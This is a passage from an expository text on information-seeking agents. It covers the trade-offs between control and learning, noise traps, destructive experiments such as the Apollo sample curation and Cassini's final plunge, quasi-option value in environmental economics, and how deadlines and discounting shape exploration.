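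### Having control without using it

The budget limits only the control an agent actually exerts. Suppose the lever has three positions: one turns the light on, one turns it off, and one releases it to show Θ. The agent's empowerment is one bit, since it can turn the light on or off. Its future learnability is also one bit, since it can release the light instead. The budget only prevents the agent from using the same observation both to control the light and to learn Θ.

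If the lever had only the release position, the agent would have the same learnability and no empowerment. Adding the on and off positions therefore gives it more options without reducing its learnability, as the inclusion argument implies. Removing the release position would leave its empowerment at one bit but reduce its learnability to zero. So the ability to control a signal doesn't reduce what an agent can learn, as long as the agent can also leave the signal alone.

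### Plasticity and the mouse in the corridor

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, prove a related result about plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. In a given environment,

plasticity = I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, O_t; A_t | A₁, …, A_(t−1))

where the sum runs over time steps and O_t comes just before A_t. Each term is the information that the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what earlier actions already reveal. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one that follows a fixed schedule whatever it sees. For a set of possible environments, Abel and colleagues take the largest value in the set.

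They define empowerment in the same way as plasticity, but with the influence running from actions to observations. An agent's plasticity is therefore its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player's actions are the other's observations. Having more chips lets Alice place more bets, so she has more influence over what Bob sees, and his play can depend more on hers.

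Their theorem 4.8 limits the sum of the two. If an agent takes n_A actions over one interval and receives n_O observations over another, and |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations, then

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(n_O log₂|O|, n_A log₂|A|)

The paper gives the number of steps in an interval as the difference between its end points, which is one too few. Empowerment here means the influence a particular agent actually exerts, so the theorem, like the entropy budget, does not limit control the agent has but does not use.

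The proof relies on a conservation law. The information shared by actions and observations equals the information that passes from actions to observations plus the information that passes from observations to actions. This total cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence. Abel and colleagues also show that either direction alone can reach this limit. If the environment sends random symbols and the agent repeats each one as its next action, plasticity is at its maximum and empowerment is zero. If the agent acts at random and the environment repeats its actions, the reverse is true.

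A mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered 0 to n from left to right, illustrates the tension. Each room has a lever and a light, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room i, pulling the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a random variable X sets it. The lever therefore does nothing in the leftmost room and fully controls the light in the rightmost. If X is a fair coin, plasticity is greatest at the left end and empowerment at the right end, with a gradual shift between them. In another version, the probabilities of X drift over time. A mouse that stays at the far right can then learn nothing about the drift, while one at the far left can observe it best.

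The mouse can only pull the lever or move to a neighboring room, so it has to keep pulling to stay where it is. X sets the lights in all the rooms when the mouse doesn't interfere, so if the mouse could sit still, the far-right room would be as good for learning as the far-left one and would also offer full control. The corridor is therefore a good model of an agent that cannot stop interfering, but a worse model of one that can choose when to interfere.

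### Why plasticity is not the same as learning

Abel and colleagues point out that plasticity and empowerment are in tension only when compared over the same pair of intervals. An agent can alternate between phases of high empowerment and phases of high plasticity. Similarly, the agent that carries its coin to the scanner controls where it goes on the first step and learns on the second.

Plasticity also concerns what an agent does, not what it believes. Suppose the mouse knows that X is a fair coin and decides its next move by looking at the light at the far left. The light strongly influences its behavior, so its plasticity is high, but the mouse learns nothing about the coin. Conversely, someone who reads a note with a four-bit code and then sits still has learned four bits without changing what she does. An agent with only two possible actions can have at most one bit of plasticity per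 step, even if each observation is a page of text. Theorem 4.8 is therefore not a limit on learning. That limit comes from the entropy budget, which depends on the observations and not on how many actions the agent has.

The difference is greatest in deterministic environments. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is always zero there because each action has only one possible result. But an agent that does not know which deterministic environment it is in may still have a lot to learn. Opening a locked box with a note inside has only one possible result, yet it can give the agent four bits of information. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their result may look puzzling, and suggest that measuring how observations influence an agent's internal state, such as its beliefs or memories, would avoid the problem.

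### Controlling the apparatus

Some kinds of control increase what an agent can learn. Suppose Θ is again an unknown bit with even odds, and interference makes a detector misreport it 25% of the time. One reading then has an information gain of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If the agent shields the detector so that it makes no errors, a reading provides the full bit.

This stays within the budget, because the reading has one bit of entropy with or without the shield. Without the shield, 0.81 bits of that entropy are noise. The shield removes the noise, so the agent can learn the full bit. If putting up the shield takes one step, an agent with one step left should take a reading immediately. With two steps left, it should put up the shield and then take a reading, which gains 1 bit in total. Two unshielded readings with independent errors would gain only 0.33 bits.

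An agent that maximized its influence on the reading would have no reason to put up the shield. The detector is equally likely to report 0 or 1 with or without the shield, so I(A; O) is zero, even though shielding changes the amount learned by 0.81 bits.

The two aims agree again if the agent points the detector at something it controls. If the detector reports the position of a lever the agent can set, the agent's empowerment is 0.19 bits without the shield and 1 bit with it. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment measures both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. Better sensors can therefore serve both aims, but which aim benefits depends on what the sensor measures.

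Access to more signals helps in another way, by increasing H(O). If the mouse in the room at the far right could also see the light at the far left, it could control one light and learn from the other. Its observation would have up to two bits of entropy instead of one, so the mouse would no longer have to choose between control and learning. The two conflict only when both must use the same part of an observation.

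How much an agent can learn about Θ from an observation depends on how much the observation's probabilities vary with Θ, given what the agent has done. Without the shield, the detector reports 1 with probability 0.75 if Θ is 1 and 0.25 if Θ is 0. With the shield, these probabilities become 1 and 0, so the detector's report reveals Θ. Controlling the light with a lever instead brings its probabilities closer together. When the lever is set to 1, the light shows 1 with certainty if Θ is 1 and with probability c if Θ is 0, so the difference disappears as c approaches 1.

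Whether something counts as apparatus or as the thing under study therefore depends on the question. Setting the heating to 20 degrees makes the indoor thermometer useless for finding out how cold the night is. But if the person wants to know how well her house holds heat, she can keep it at 20 degrees and measure how much fuel that takes. An agent that maximizes learning has reason to seek this kind of control, along with better access and less noise, but not to control the quantity it is trying to discover.

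### Why fresh randomness is not knowledge

If an agent learns less from observations that it controls, it may seem that it should look for observations it cannot predict. But an observation can be unpredictable because of noise. For a particular action a, the entropy of the observation divides into

H(O | a) = I(Θ; O | a) + E[H(O | a, Θ)]

where the last term is the noise that would remain if the agent knew Θ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define two idealized agents that differ in how they treat this term. An entropy-seeking agent maximizes the entropy of its future observations, including the noise. An information-seeking agent maximizes only the information that those observations provide about which environment it is in.

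Suppose each agent can flip either the coin that might be weighted or one that it knows to be fair. The entropy seeker prefers the fair coin, because its flip has one bit of entropy and the other coin's has 0.81 bits. The information seeker prefers the coin it is unsure about, because that is the only one it can learn anything from.

Aslanides and colleagues explain why the two agents agree when there is no noise. If an agent considers only deterministic environments possible, it can be unsure of its next observation only if it is unsure which environment it is in. Leike and Hutter report that both agents eventually learn to act optimally by their own standards in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. The information seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

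*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) tested approximate versions of these agents in a simulated maze. In one experiment, a source of random observations was next to the starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents, which use different formulas to reward improbable observations, stopped exploring and watched the noise. The information-seeking agent explored as usual, because the noise did not change its beliefs.

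Aslanides also ran the agents in a maze whose only source of noise was a dispenser that gave a reward at random 75% of the time. The agents had to learn about each square separately. After 200 steps, the information seeker had visited 98.8% of the reachable squares on average, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the two entropy seekers. Aslanides attributes part of the weakest agent's shortfall to its planning algorithm, which cannot easily handle rewards that have no upper limit, so noise does not explain the whole difference.

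The agents also behaved differently when they knew the maze's layout and that it had exactly one dispenser. Once they found it, they had nothing left to learn. The information seeker then wandered at random, because every action had zero value to it. The entropy seekers stayed at the dispenser indefinitely, because its payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict.

This is the noisy television problem again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits it to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues and describes it as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors. An agent that seeks novelty or prediction errors cannot tell the two apart.

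The television may already be on, or the agent may have a remote control. *CIG* (2026) tests exploration methods in environments of the second kind, where an action by the agent replaces part of what it sees with new random content. The agent fully controls when the content changes but has no control over what appears.

Such a television offers different amounts of surprise, control and learning. Suppose that pressing the remote brings up one of 1,024 equally likely pictures, that not pressing it leaves the old picture in place, and that the agent knows all this. Each press produces ten bits of entropy. The agent's empowerment is 0.99 bits, because it can decide whether the picture changes, except when a press happens to bring up the old picture again. Its information gain is zero, because it already knows how the television works. An agent that seeks surprise would therefore keep pressing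 the remote, while one that maximizes empowerment would value it slightly less than an ordinary light switch, which gives one full bit of control. An agent that seeks only to learn would have no reason to use it.

The trap does not always do much harm. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent rewarded for novelty spent roughly two to four times as much of its time in the room with the noisy television as an agent trained to reach goals. Yet the television reduced the novelty seeker's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. Neither agent was maximizing information gain, so the experiment does not show how an agent that did so would behave.

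### Control and learning in a single objective

One way to make an agent value both control and learning is to include both in its objective. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show how an objective can contain both without anyone adding the two terms by hand. They describe an agent's preferences as a desired distribution p̃(O) over future observations and compare two ways of pursuing them.

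An agent with an evidence objective maximizes E[log p̃(O)], so it tries to bring about the observations that it desires most. An agent with a divergence objective tries to make the distribution of its future observations, p(O), match the desired one. It does this by minimizing

D(p ‖ p̃) = −H(O) − E[log p̃(O)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If an agent wants two outcomes equally, the evidence objective is satisfied when it always gets the same one, but the divergence objective requires it to get each of them half the time. The difference is the entropy term. Millidge and colleagues describe the divergence objective as keeping the future as broad as possible while the agent attains its goals.

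If the observations depend on something hidden, the entropy includes information gain, by the same division as before. An agent with a divergence objective therefore explores in order to learn, while one with an evidence objective does not.

Millidge and colleagues then extend the divergence objective to cover the agent's actions and to separate the past from the future. The agent maximizes two of the resulting terms. The first, which they call generalized empowerment, favors futures in which the agent's observations reveal more about its states and actions than it could have predicted from the past. They argue that this leads the agent toward situations it can control. The second, filtering information gain, is what future states reveal about past ones. Suppose a rat has pulled a lever that unlocks one of two doors, but the rat doesn't know which. Filtering information gain gives it a reason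 to try the doors to find out which one the lever unlocked.

Control and learning therefore appear as separate terms, and an agent can gain in one while losing in the other. But empowerment and information gain, as defined earlier, partly overlap. Millidge and colleagues say that generalized empowerment also drives exploration, including exploration of the unknown parameters of the agent's model, so it includes some learning.

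The objective can also reward noise. Suppose the agent has no preferences among its possible observations, so that p̃ is uniform. Minimizing the divergence then means maximizing H(O), as an entropy seeker does, and static on a television maximizes H(O). In the example of the lever and the light, if the agent randomizes its pulls, H(O) is one bit whether the light copies the lever, shows the unknown bit, or does each half the time. An agent that wants only the broadest possible future would therefore be indifferent among the three lights, but a learner would choose the one it cannot control.

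## Experiments that use up what they test

A destructive experiment makes the thing tested, or the means of testing it, unavailable afterwards. An agent that interferes with a signal can usually stop and learn from the signal later, but an agent that dissolves a rock in acid can't test that rock again. Similarly, striking a match to see whether it lights uses up the match, and flying a probe into a planet to sample its atmosphere destroys the probe. In each case the agent gives up options to get a result, and it has to work out whether the result is worth the loss.

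### The price of destruction

Suppose an agent with T steps left is choosing between a destructive experiment x and a harmless one y. By the recursion for future learnability, it should choose x when

I(x) + E L_(T−1)(s_x, b_x) > I(y) + E L_(T−1)(s_y, b_y)

where s_x and b_x are the physical state and the belief that x leaves behind, and likewise for y.

Future learnability also falls when an agent simply learns the answer, as it does by scanning the coin. To isolate the damage, compare x with an imaginary experiment that gives the same result but leaves the sample intact. The price of destruction is the difference in what the agent could still learn:

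price(x) = E[ L_(T−1)(s_intact, b_x) − L_(T−1)(s_x, b_x) ]

Using up a sample doesn't reduce what the agent can learn later if the agent has no further questions about it, if another sample would serve just as well, or if no suitable instrument will arrive in time. Losing an option therefore matters only if the agent could have learned something from it. Someone who grinds up a rock can no longer carve, sell or display it, but this doesn't matter to a learner who only wants to know what the rock is made of.

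### A rock with two secrets

Suppose two unknown bits describe the composition of the researcher's single rock sample. A harmless scan always reads the same one of these bits, while a destructive assay reads both. Three more bits describe the rock's magnetic history, and an instrument that arrives at step 3 can read them without damaging the rock. All five bits are independent, and the researcher can run one experiment per step.

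| Horizon | A best plan | Total bits | What happens to the rock |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Assay | 2 | Destroyed at step 1 |
| 2 | Assay at either step | 2 | Destroyed |
| 3 | Scan, wait, read the magnetic history | 4 | Kept |
| 4 | Scan, wait, read the magnetic history, assay | 5 | Destroyed at step 4 |

At horizons 1 and 2, an assay at the first step loses no later information, because the magnetic instrument will arrive too late. At horizons 3 and 4, it loses three bits, more than the assay can gain. A one-step learner ignores this loss and grinds the rock at once, since the assay offers two bits and the scan only one. It ends up with two bits at every horizon.

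The rock survives only when the horizon is three steps. At step 3, destroying it would again sacrifice no future learning, because no steps remain afterwards. The researcher still spares the rock because she has time for only one more experiment, and the magnetic reading offers three bits while the assay would add only one to what she learned from the scan. With a fourth step she does both, leaving the assay until last, so foresight delays the destruction by three steps but does not prevent it.

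The arrival of a better instrument is usually uncertain. Suppose the horizon is three steps and the magnetic instrument arrives at step 3 with probability q. If it doesn't arrive, the researcher can still run the assay at that step and read the second composition bit. Scanning first and then waiting therefore yields

1 + 3q + (1 − q) = 2 + 2q

bits on average. An immediate assay yields two, so waiting is better for any q above zero. It is an easy choice because waiting costs nothing: the assay will be just as good at step 3 as at step 1.

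If the rock might crumble in storage, waiting carries a risk. With a 10% chance of crumbling between one step and the next, the rock lasts until step 3 with probability 0.81. Waiting then yields an average of 1 + 0.81(1 + 2q) bits, which is more than two only if q is above about 12%. The case for preservation therefore depends on both how well the sample keeps and what future instruments might do.

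### Breaking a few units from a batch

An agent can also lose little by destroying a sample if it has spares. If the rock has the same composition throughout, the researcher can grind a chip from it at the first step and keep the rest for the magnetic instrument. She then learns all five bits in three steps, one step sooner than if she had to treat the rock as a single piece.

Destructive strength testing relies on the same idea. A factory can check a batch of 1,000 bolts by pulling a few until they snap, then sell the rest. Suppose that, with equal probability, either every bolt in the batch holds its rated load or half of them fail below it. The probabilities are the same as for the coin that might be weighted, so one test gains 0.311 bits and ten gain 0.994 bits. The factory can use the remaining 990 bolts to answer any further question about the batch, so breaking the first ten takes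 away practically none of its ability to learn more.

This depends on what the factory wants to know. If each bolt's strength were independent of the others', breaking ten would reveal the strength of those ten and nothing about the bolts for sale. Spare bolts are useful to a learner only to the extent that testing them would give the same results as testing the others.

The factory stops after a few tests, with most of the batch intact, because it wants bolts to sell. An agent that wanted only to learn about the batch would have about 0.006 bits of uncertainty left on average after ten tests, and it would keep breaking bolts to reduce that further unless it had a better use for its time.

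### Apollo samples kept for later instruments

NASA's handling of its Moon rocks looks much like the four-step plan for the rock. The six Apollo landings brought back 382 kilograms of material in 2,196 samples. NASA left six of these unexamined until 2019 so that later scientists could study them with better equipment, Gross, Zeigler and colleagues report in *Apollo Next Generation Sample Analysis (ANGSA) samples*. Lori Glaze, then NASA's director of planetary science, said the agency had expected science and technology to evolve and allow researchers "to address new questions in the future".

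Two of the six came from a double tube that an Apollo 17 astronaut hammered into a landslide deposit in December 1972. The upper half, sample 73002, held 430 grams of material. Gross and colleagues report that staff took it, still in its bags, to a medical X-ray facility in early 1973. The harmless scan showed a column of soil about 23.5 centimeters long with a number of gaps. The sample then stayed in nitrogen-filled cabinets until 2019.

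Astronauts had sealed the lower half, sample 73001, in a vacuum container on the Moon. Opening such a container is a destructive experiment because any lunar gas inside can escape only once. According to NASA's *Fifty Years Later, Curators Unveil One of Last Sealed Apollo Samples*, the team first pierced the inner container to extract the gas. The team also had the tube scanned in three dimensions before pushing out the soil in March 2022 and dividing it into half-centimeter sections. The scan permanently recorded the arrangement of the soil's layers. It also showed that the tube was unusually full, so the team could adapt its plan for emptying it.

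NASA has since turned this order of work into a procedure. A decision chart in *Lunar Sample Curation* (Gross, 2025) sorts proposed studies of new Moon samples partly by whether researchers can do them without altering or touching the material. Harmless tests that take little time belong at the start of a campaign, like the scan in the rock example, because they use up none of the sample and can improve the destructive tests that follow.

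At least one result depended on the wait. Brown University's *With new analysis, Apollo samples brought to Earth in 1972 reveal exotic* (2025) reports that James Dottin and colleagues measured sulfur isotopes in volcanic material from the double tube with a technique that did not exist in 1972. They found far less sulfur-33 than in rocks on Earth. The difference may come from chemical reactions in a short-lived early lunar atmosphere, or the sulfur may come from the Mars-sized body whose collision with Earth is thought to have formed the Moon.

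The result may not have required untouched tubes. Gross reports that about 83% of the Apollo collection by mass is still pristine, so most of what NASA preserved was in samples that scientists had already begun to study. Six sealed or unopened samples out of 2,196 add little to that reserve. They matter most for studying evidence that ordinary storage would spoil, such as the gases trapped in the soil.

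Dottin's result also shows why the expected loss of future learning is an imperfect guide to whether to destroy a sample. He had expected the Moon's sulfur to match Earth's. Someone who was 95% sure of a match would have expected to gain at most 0.29 bits from checking, and someone in 1972 who had never thought of the question would have left it out of the calculation. Future learnability covers only the unknown Θ that the agent has written down. A researcher who suspects that her list of questions is incomplete therefore has a reason to keep more of the sample than the formula recommends, though she cannot say exactly how much more.

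### Layers, bones and museum specimens

Archaeological excavation destroys the arrangement of the layers it uncovers. Excavators can store the finds and record where each one lay, but nobody can dig the same deposit twice. Leaving part of a site in the ground keeps it available for methods that do not yet exist. The same choice comes up in the laboratory, where extracting DNA from a bone or dating it uses up part of the bone.

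Pálsdóttir, Bläuer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Not a limitless resource* that destructive sampling of animal remains from archaeological sites has increased much faster than efforts to collect and curate them. One likely reason is that a laboratory that drills into a bone gets the result, while much of the lost opportunity to learn from it falls on researchers who would have studied the bone decades later. A laboratory that maximized only its own information gain would therefore destroy too much for the good of the field as a whole.

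Museums face the same problem with plants and insects. *Developing the Protocol Infrastructure for DNA Sequencing Natural History Collections* describes the choice between damaging a specimen with present methods and preserving it for better ones. It advises researchers to weigh the chance of success, the scientific value of the result, the amount of material needed and the benefits of waiting. Some methods need only two milligrams of dry plant tissue or a single insect leg, which leaves most of the specimen for later work.

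*Novel Substrates as Sources of Ancient DNA* goes further and argues that researchers should use destructive techniques on finite archaeological material only if success is very likely. An agent that maximizes learning would vary this standard with how replaceable the material is. It would try a method with a 5% chance of success on a common beetle with thousands of duplicates, because destroying one loses almost no information. A failed attempt on a unique specimen can destroy everything that a better method would have revealed.

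Practicing on less valuable material can change the calculation. Suppose a unique bone holds four bits of information about an extinct animal. A destructive method is available now, and it is equally likely to work or fail on bones of this type. If it works, it reads all four bits, and if it fails, it ruins the bone. A harmless method that can read three of the four bits will certainly arrive later.

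The researcher expects to learn two bits if she uses the destructive method immediately and three if she waits, so she should keep the bone and wait. But if she has a worthless bone of the same type, she can test the method on it first. If the method works, she uses it on the unique bone and learns four bits. Otherwise she waits and learns three. This raises her expected total to 3.5 bits. *Developing the Protocol Infrastructure for DNA Sequencing Natural History Collections* recommends using specimens with poor records or many duplicates for such tests. With the practice run, the researcher becomes willing to destroy the unique bone half the time, but she no longer risks destroying it for nothing.

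Researchers learn less from a destructive test when records are poor, but the test uses up just as much of the sample. *A Beginner’s Guide for Using Bone in Marine Mammal Research* recommends working with an archaeologist when sampling ancient bones, because a researcher who doesn't understand where a bone came from can badly misinterpret the data.

### Cassini's last dive

On September 15, 2017, the Cassini spacecraft flew into Saturn's atmosphere at 113,000 kilometers per hour and broke apart. This experiment used up the instrument rather than the thing it measured. Cassini had orbited Saturn since 2004, and NASA had extended its original four-year mission twice.

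The plunge produced data that no safe orbit could have provided. According to ESA's *Cassini concludes pioneering mission at Saturn*, the spacecraft transmitted in near real time until its antenna could no longer point at Earth, about a minute after it entered the atmosphere. In its final moments it made the deepest measurements so far of the atmosphere's composition and temperature. The plunge followed 22 weekly dives, which NASA called the "Grand Finale".

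Little was lost by destroying the spacecraft at that point, because it was running out of fuel. Eos reports that scientists had decided in 2014 on the plunge. Leaving Cassini in orbit was also risky because, as SpaceNews explains, without fuel it might one day have hit Enceladus or Titan, two moons that its data had shown to be potentially habitable. A collision could have contaminated them and made it harder for a later mission to tell whether any life it found was native.

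Suppose a drifting Cassini could still have taught scientists d bits, that the clean moons could teach later missions M bits, and that a collision would spoil all of this with probability r. A learner should choose the plunge when

I(plunge) + M > d + (1 − r)M, or equivalently I(plunge) + rM > d

If the moons had 1,000 bits to offer and the risk of contaminating them was 1%, protecting them would save an expected ten bits. That could justify Cassini's plunge even if it returned no data. But those bits count only for a learner whose horizon includes missions after Cassini.

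"We didn't have any choice", program manager Earl Maize told SpaceNews about the decision to destroy Cassini, adding that the craft had to be disposed of properly. Because Cassini's managers did not describe the decision as a way to learn more, the case is weak evidence that people will sacrifice an instrument for information. It is better evidence for the timing that the rule recommends. Once an instrument is going to be lost anyway, destroying it gives up little future learning, so its last days are the time for experiments that would have been reckless earlier.

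### When waiting teaches nothing

Two economics papers make a well-known argument for preservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road through the forests around Paris. They showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too readily. When better information is coming, waiting for it has a benefit that economists call quasi-option value.

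*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the argument as a two-period model. For example, suppose that developing a whole forest earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the developed land is equally likely to earn 100 or lose 60. Developing part of the forest earns or loses a proportional share, and land left as forest earns zero.

If the planner expects to learn nothing before the second period, she should develop at once. The average second-period result is 20, so developing now is worth 30 and waiting is worth only 20. But if she will find out before the second period whether development is a good idea, she can wait and develop only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 1/2 × 100 = 50, and the quasi-option value is 50 − 20 = 30.

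This argument works only if the information arrives whether or not the planner develops anything. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that the conclusion changes when the planner can learn only by developing. Freeman assumed that developing any part of the area, however small, reveals everything. With the same numbers as before, the choices have these values.

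| Share of the forest developed now | Information arrives by itself | Only development brings information |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50 | 20 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| All | 30 | 30 |

The planner should leave the whole forest alone if information arrives by itself. But if information comes only from development, leaving the forest alone is the worst of the three choices, and developing 1% is the best. Developing 1% earns 0.1 in the first period, has an expected loss of 0.3 if the news is bad, and lets the planner decide about the other 99% with full information.

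If the project is all or nothing, like a dam, the middle row does not apply. The advice still reverses, from waiting (50 against 30) to developing (30 against 20), but the planner no longer develops in order to learn. Once she has built the dam, she has nothing left to decide, so the information is worthless to her. She builds because she would learn nothing by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

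Unlike the planner, a learner seeks information even when it can't use it. Suppose the possible loss in the second period is 140 instead of 60. Developing the whole forest is then worth 10 + 50 − 70 = −10, so a planner with an all-or-nothing project leaves the forest alone. An agent that wanted only to know whether the project would turn out well would clear the entire forest to gain one bit, provided that it could learn nothing more valuable from the forest.

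With a divisible project, the planner's answer depends on how large a test she needs. If she has to develop a share c before she learns anything, the test is worth

10c + 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 140c = 50 − 60c

so she should run it if c is below 5/6. The learner would run it at any size, but it too would prefer the smallest test that answers the question if the remaining forest held answers to other questions. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on preservation. The price of destruction likewise measures learning that an intact forest would allow, but in bits instead of money.

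Which column of the table applies depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann agree that drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. They argue that most environmental decisions are different because the main uncertainty is about what would be lost. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. This research takes effort and money, but the original argument for waiting still applies.

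Information also tends to arrive gradually. *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2024) models many people deciding when to adopt a new technology, where each irreversible adoption adds a little public evidence about how good it is. Adopting early speeds up everyone's learning, but waiting lets a person decide with better information. People who consider only their own interests tend to wait too long, because they ignore the value of their evidence to others. The laboratory that drills into a bone may instead act too soon, because it ignores the evidence it takes away from others.

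*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) models a planner who may receive news about a forest's value without doing anything, but is more likely to learn something if she clears part of it. Suppose that preserving the whole forest costs 0.3 in the first period, and that in the second period it either gains 1 or costs 2, with equal probability. Half the time, news of which it will be arrives by itself. Without news, the planner will clear the forest in the second period, since preserving it would cost 0.5 on average. Keeping all of it for now is therefore worth −0.3 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = −0.05, which is worse than clearing everything immediately, worth zero.

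Now suppose that clearing a share of the forest adds half that share to the chance of news. If the planner clears 60%, the chance rises to 80%, and the remaining 40% of the forest is worth 0.4 × (−0.3 + 0.8 × 1/2) = 0.04. This is the best she can do, so she keeps 40% of a forest that she would have cleared entirely if destructive tests were impossible. Attanasi and Montesano describe such a planner as destroying only a small part of the forest, but their formulas imply that she never keeps more than half.

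The effect reverses when preservation is cheaper. If keeping the forest for the first period costs 0.2 instead of 0.3, a planner who can only wait for information keeps all of it, but one who can also learn by clearing forest clears 40%.

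## How much is left to learn and how much time remains

A better instrument is useless to a learner that already has its answer or will run out of time before it can use the instrument. Empowerment doesn't depend on how much is left to learn or how much time remains. An agent that maximizes learning and one that maximizes empowerment can therefore behave alike early in a campaign and differently later.

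### The entropy ceiling

An agent's total information gain about a fixed unknown cannot exceed its initial uncertainty, H(b₀), because the gains from successive experiments add up to H(b₀) − E[H(b_T)]. An agent trying to find which of 1,024 equally likely codes opens a safe can learn at most ten bits, however long it works and whatever equipment it has.

The ceiling also limits how many worthwhile experiments there can be. With a 10-bit question, an agent can expect to run at most 100 experiments that each have an information gain of 0.1 bits or more. Some designs rely on this limit to make an agent stop exploring. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent that pursues reward but switches to exploring whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter explain that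 BayesExp's exploratory phases become rarer because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the same argument to prove that a related agent's probability of exploring falls to zero.

Many practical algorithms add information gain to an ordinary reward as a bonus. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this bonus shrinks to zero as the agent's beliefs settle on the truth, provided that its prior did not rule the truth out. The speed depends on how complicated the question is. For an agent learning a smooth function from n data points, they give the rate

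n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of inputs and α measures the function's smoothness. If α is 2, halving the bonus takes eight times as much data with two inputs and 32 times as much with six.

As the bonus fades, the ordinary reward increasingly determines what the agent does. A pure learner has no other reward, so it becomes indifferent only when there is nothing left to learn. It then has no reason to acquire more instruments or give up the ones it has. An empowerment maximizer with nothing left to learn would still move from the corner of the tiled floor to the middle.

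There is no limit to how much can be learned about some questions. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber point out in *Planning to Be Surprised* (2011) that the expected total information gain from flipping it grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of flips. The first 100 flips provide about 2.7 bits and the first 10,000 about 6.0, so each additional bit takes more flips than the last.

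### Three days to acquire better instruments

Suppose a learner can read one bit a day. It can also spend three days, learning nothing, to acquire instruments that read ten bits a day. The table shows how many bits it has learned by its deadline.

| Deadline, in days | 10-bit question, keeps reading | 10-bit question, acquires first | Endless question, keeps reading | Endless question, acquires first |
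|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 270 |

For the 10-bit question, acquiring the instruments is strictly better only for deadlines of four to nine days, because a shorter deadline leaves no time to use them and a longer one lets the learner read everything without them. For the endless question, acquiring them is better for every deadline of four days or more, and each extra day adds nine bits to the advantage.

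A finite question also gives the learner less reason to acquire the instruments early. If the deadline is nine days away, the learner can read for five days, spend three acquiring the instruments, and read the last five bits on day 9. With an endless question, it learns nine fewer bits for each day it delays acquiring them.

The coin with an unknown probability of heads is an intermediate case. Suppose the learner can either flip it once a day, or spend three days preparing and then flip it ten times a day. More flips always provide more information, so the learner gains more information by preparing whenever the deadline is at least four days away, as with the endless question. But the advantage never exceeds about 1.7 bits.

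### When early learning counts for more

Discounting makes a bit learned today worth more than a bit learned tomorrow. Suppose the learner has no deadline, but each day of delay multiplies the value of a bit by γ. For the 10-bit question, a learner with γ = 1 doesn't care whether it acquires the instruments, since it will learn all ten bits either way. With γ = 0.9, acquiring them is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, while reading one bit a day is worth 6.51. The learner gets all ten bits on day 4 with the instruments, whereas the average bit arrives on day 5.5 without them.

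A very impatient learner keeps reading, because acquisition begins with three empty days. With γ = 0.5, acquisition is worth only 1.25, compared with 2.00 for reading. The break-even point is about 0.66, so moderate discounting gives the learner a reason to acquire, but heavy discounting removes it. If the question has seven bits or fewer, no amount of discounting makes acquisition worthwhile, since the average bit would arrive by day 4 through reading anyway. If the question is endless, the learner acquires whenever γ is above about 0.46 (γ³ > 1/10).

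In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, a learner with discount factor γ plans as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of being forced out of its environment at each step. For the 10-bit question, the learner therefore stops investing once the daily risk of removal exceeds about one in three.

Cohen and colleagues use the idea of an effective horizon, the time beyond which an agent gives little weight to what happens. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, at least 95% of the weight falls on the next 29 days, and with γ = 0.66 it falls on the next eight. Under other kinds of discounting, the horizon can change over time. If day t has weight 1/t², an agent on day 10 gives roughly half its weight to the next ten days, and an agent on day 100 gives roughly half to the next hundred, so the agent becomes more patient with age.

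### What a campaign learner adds

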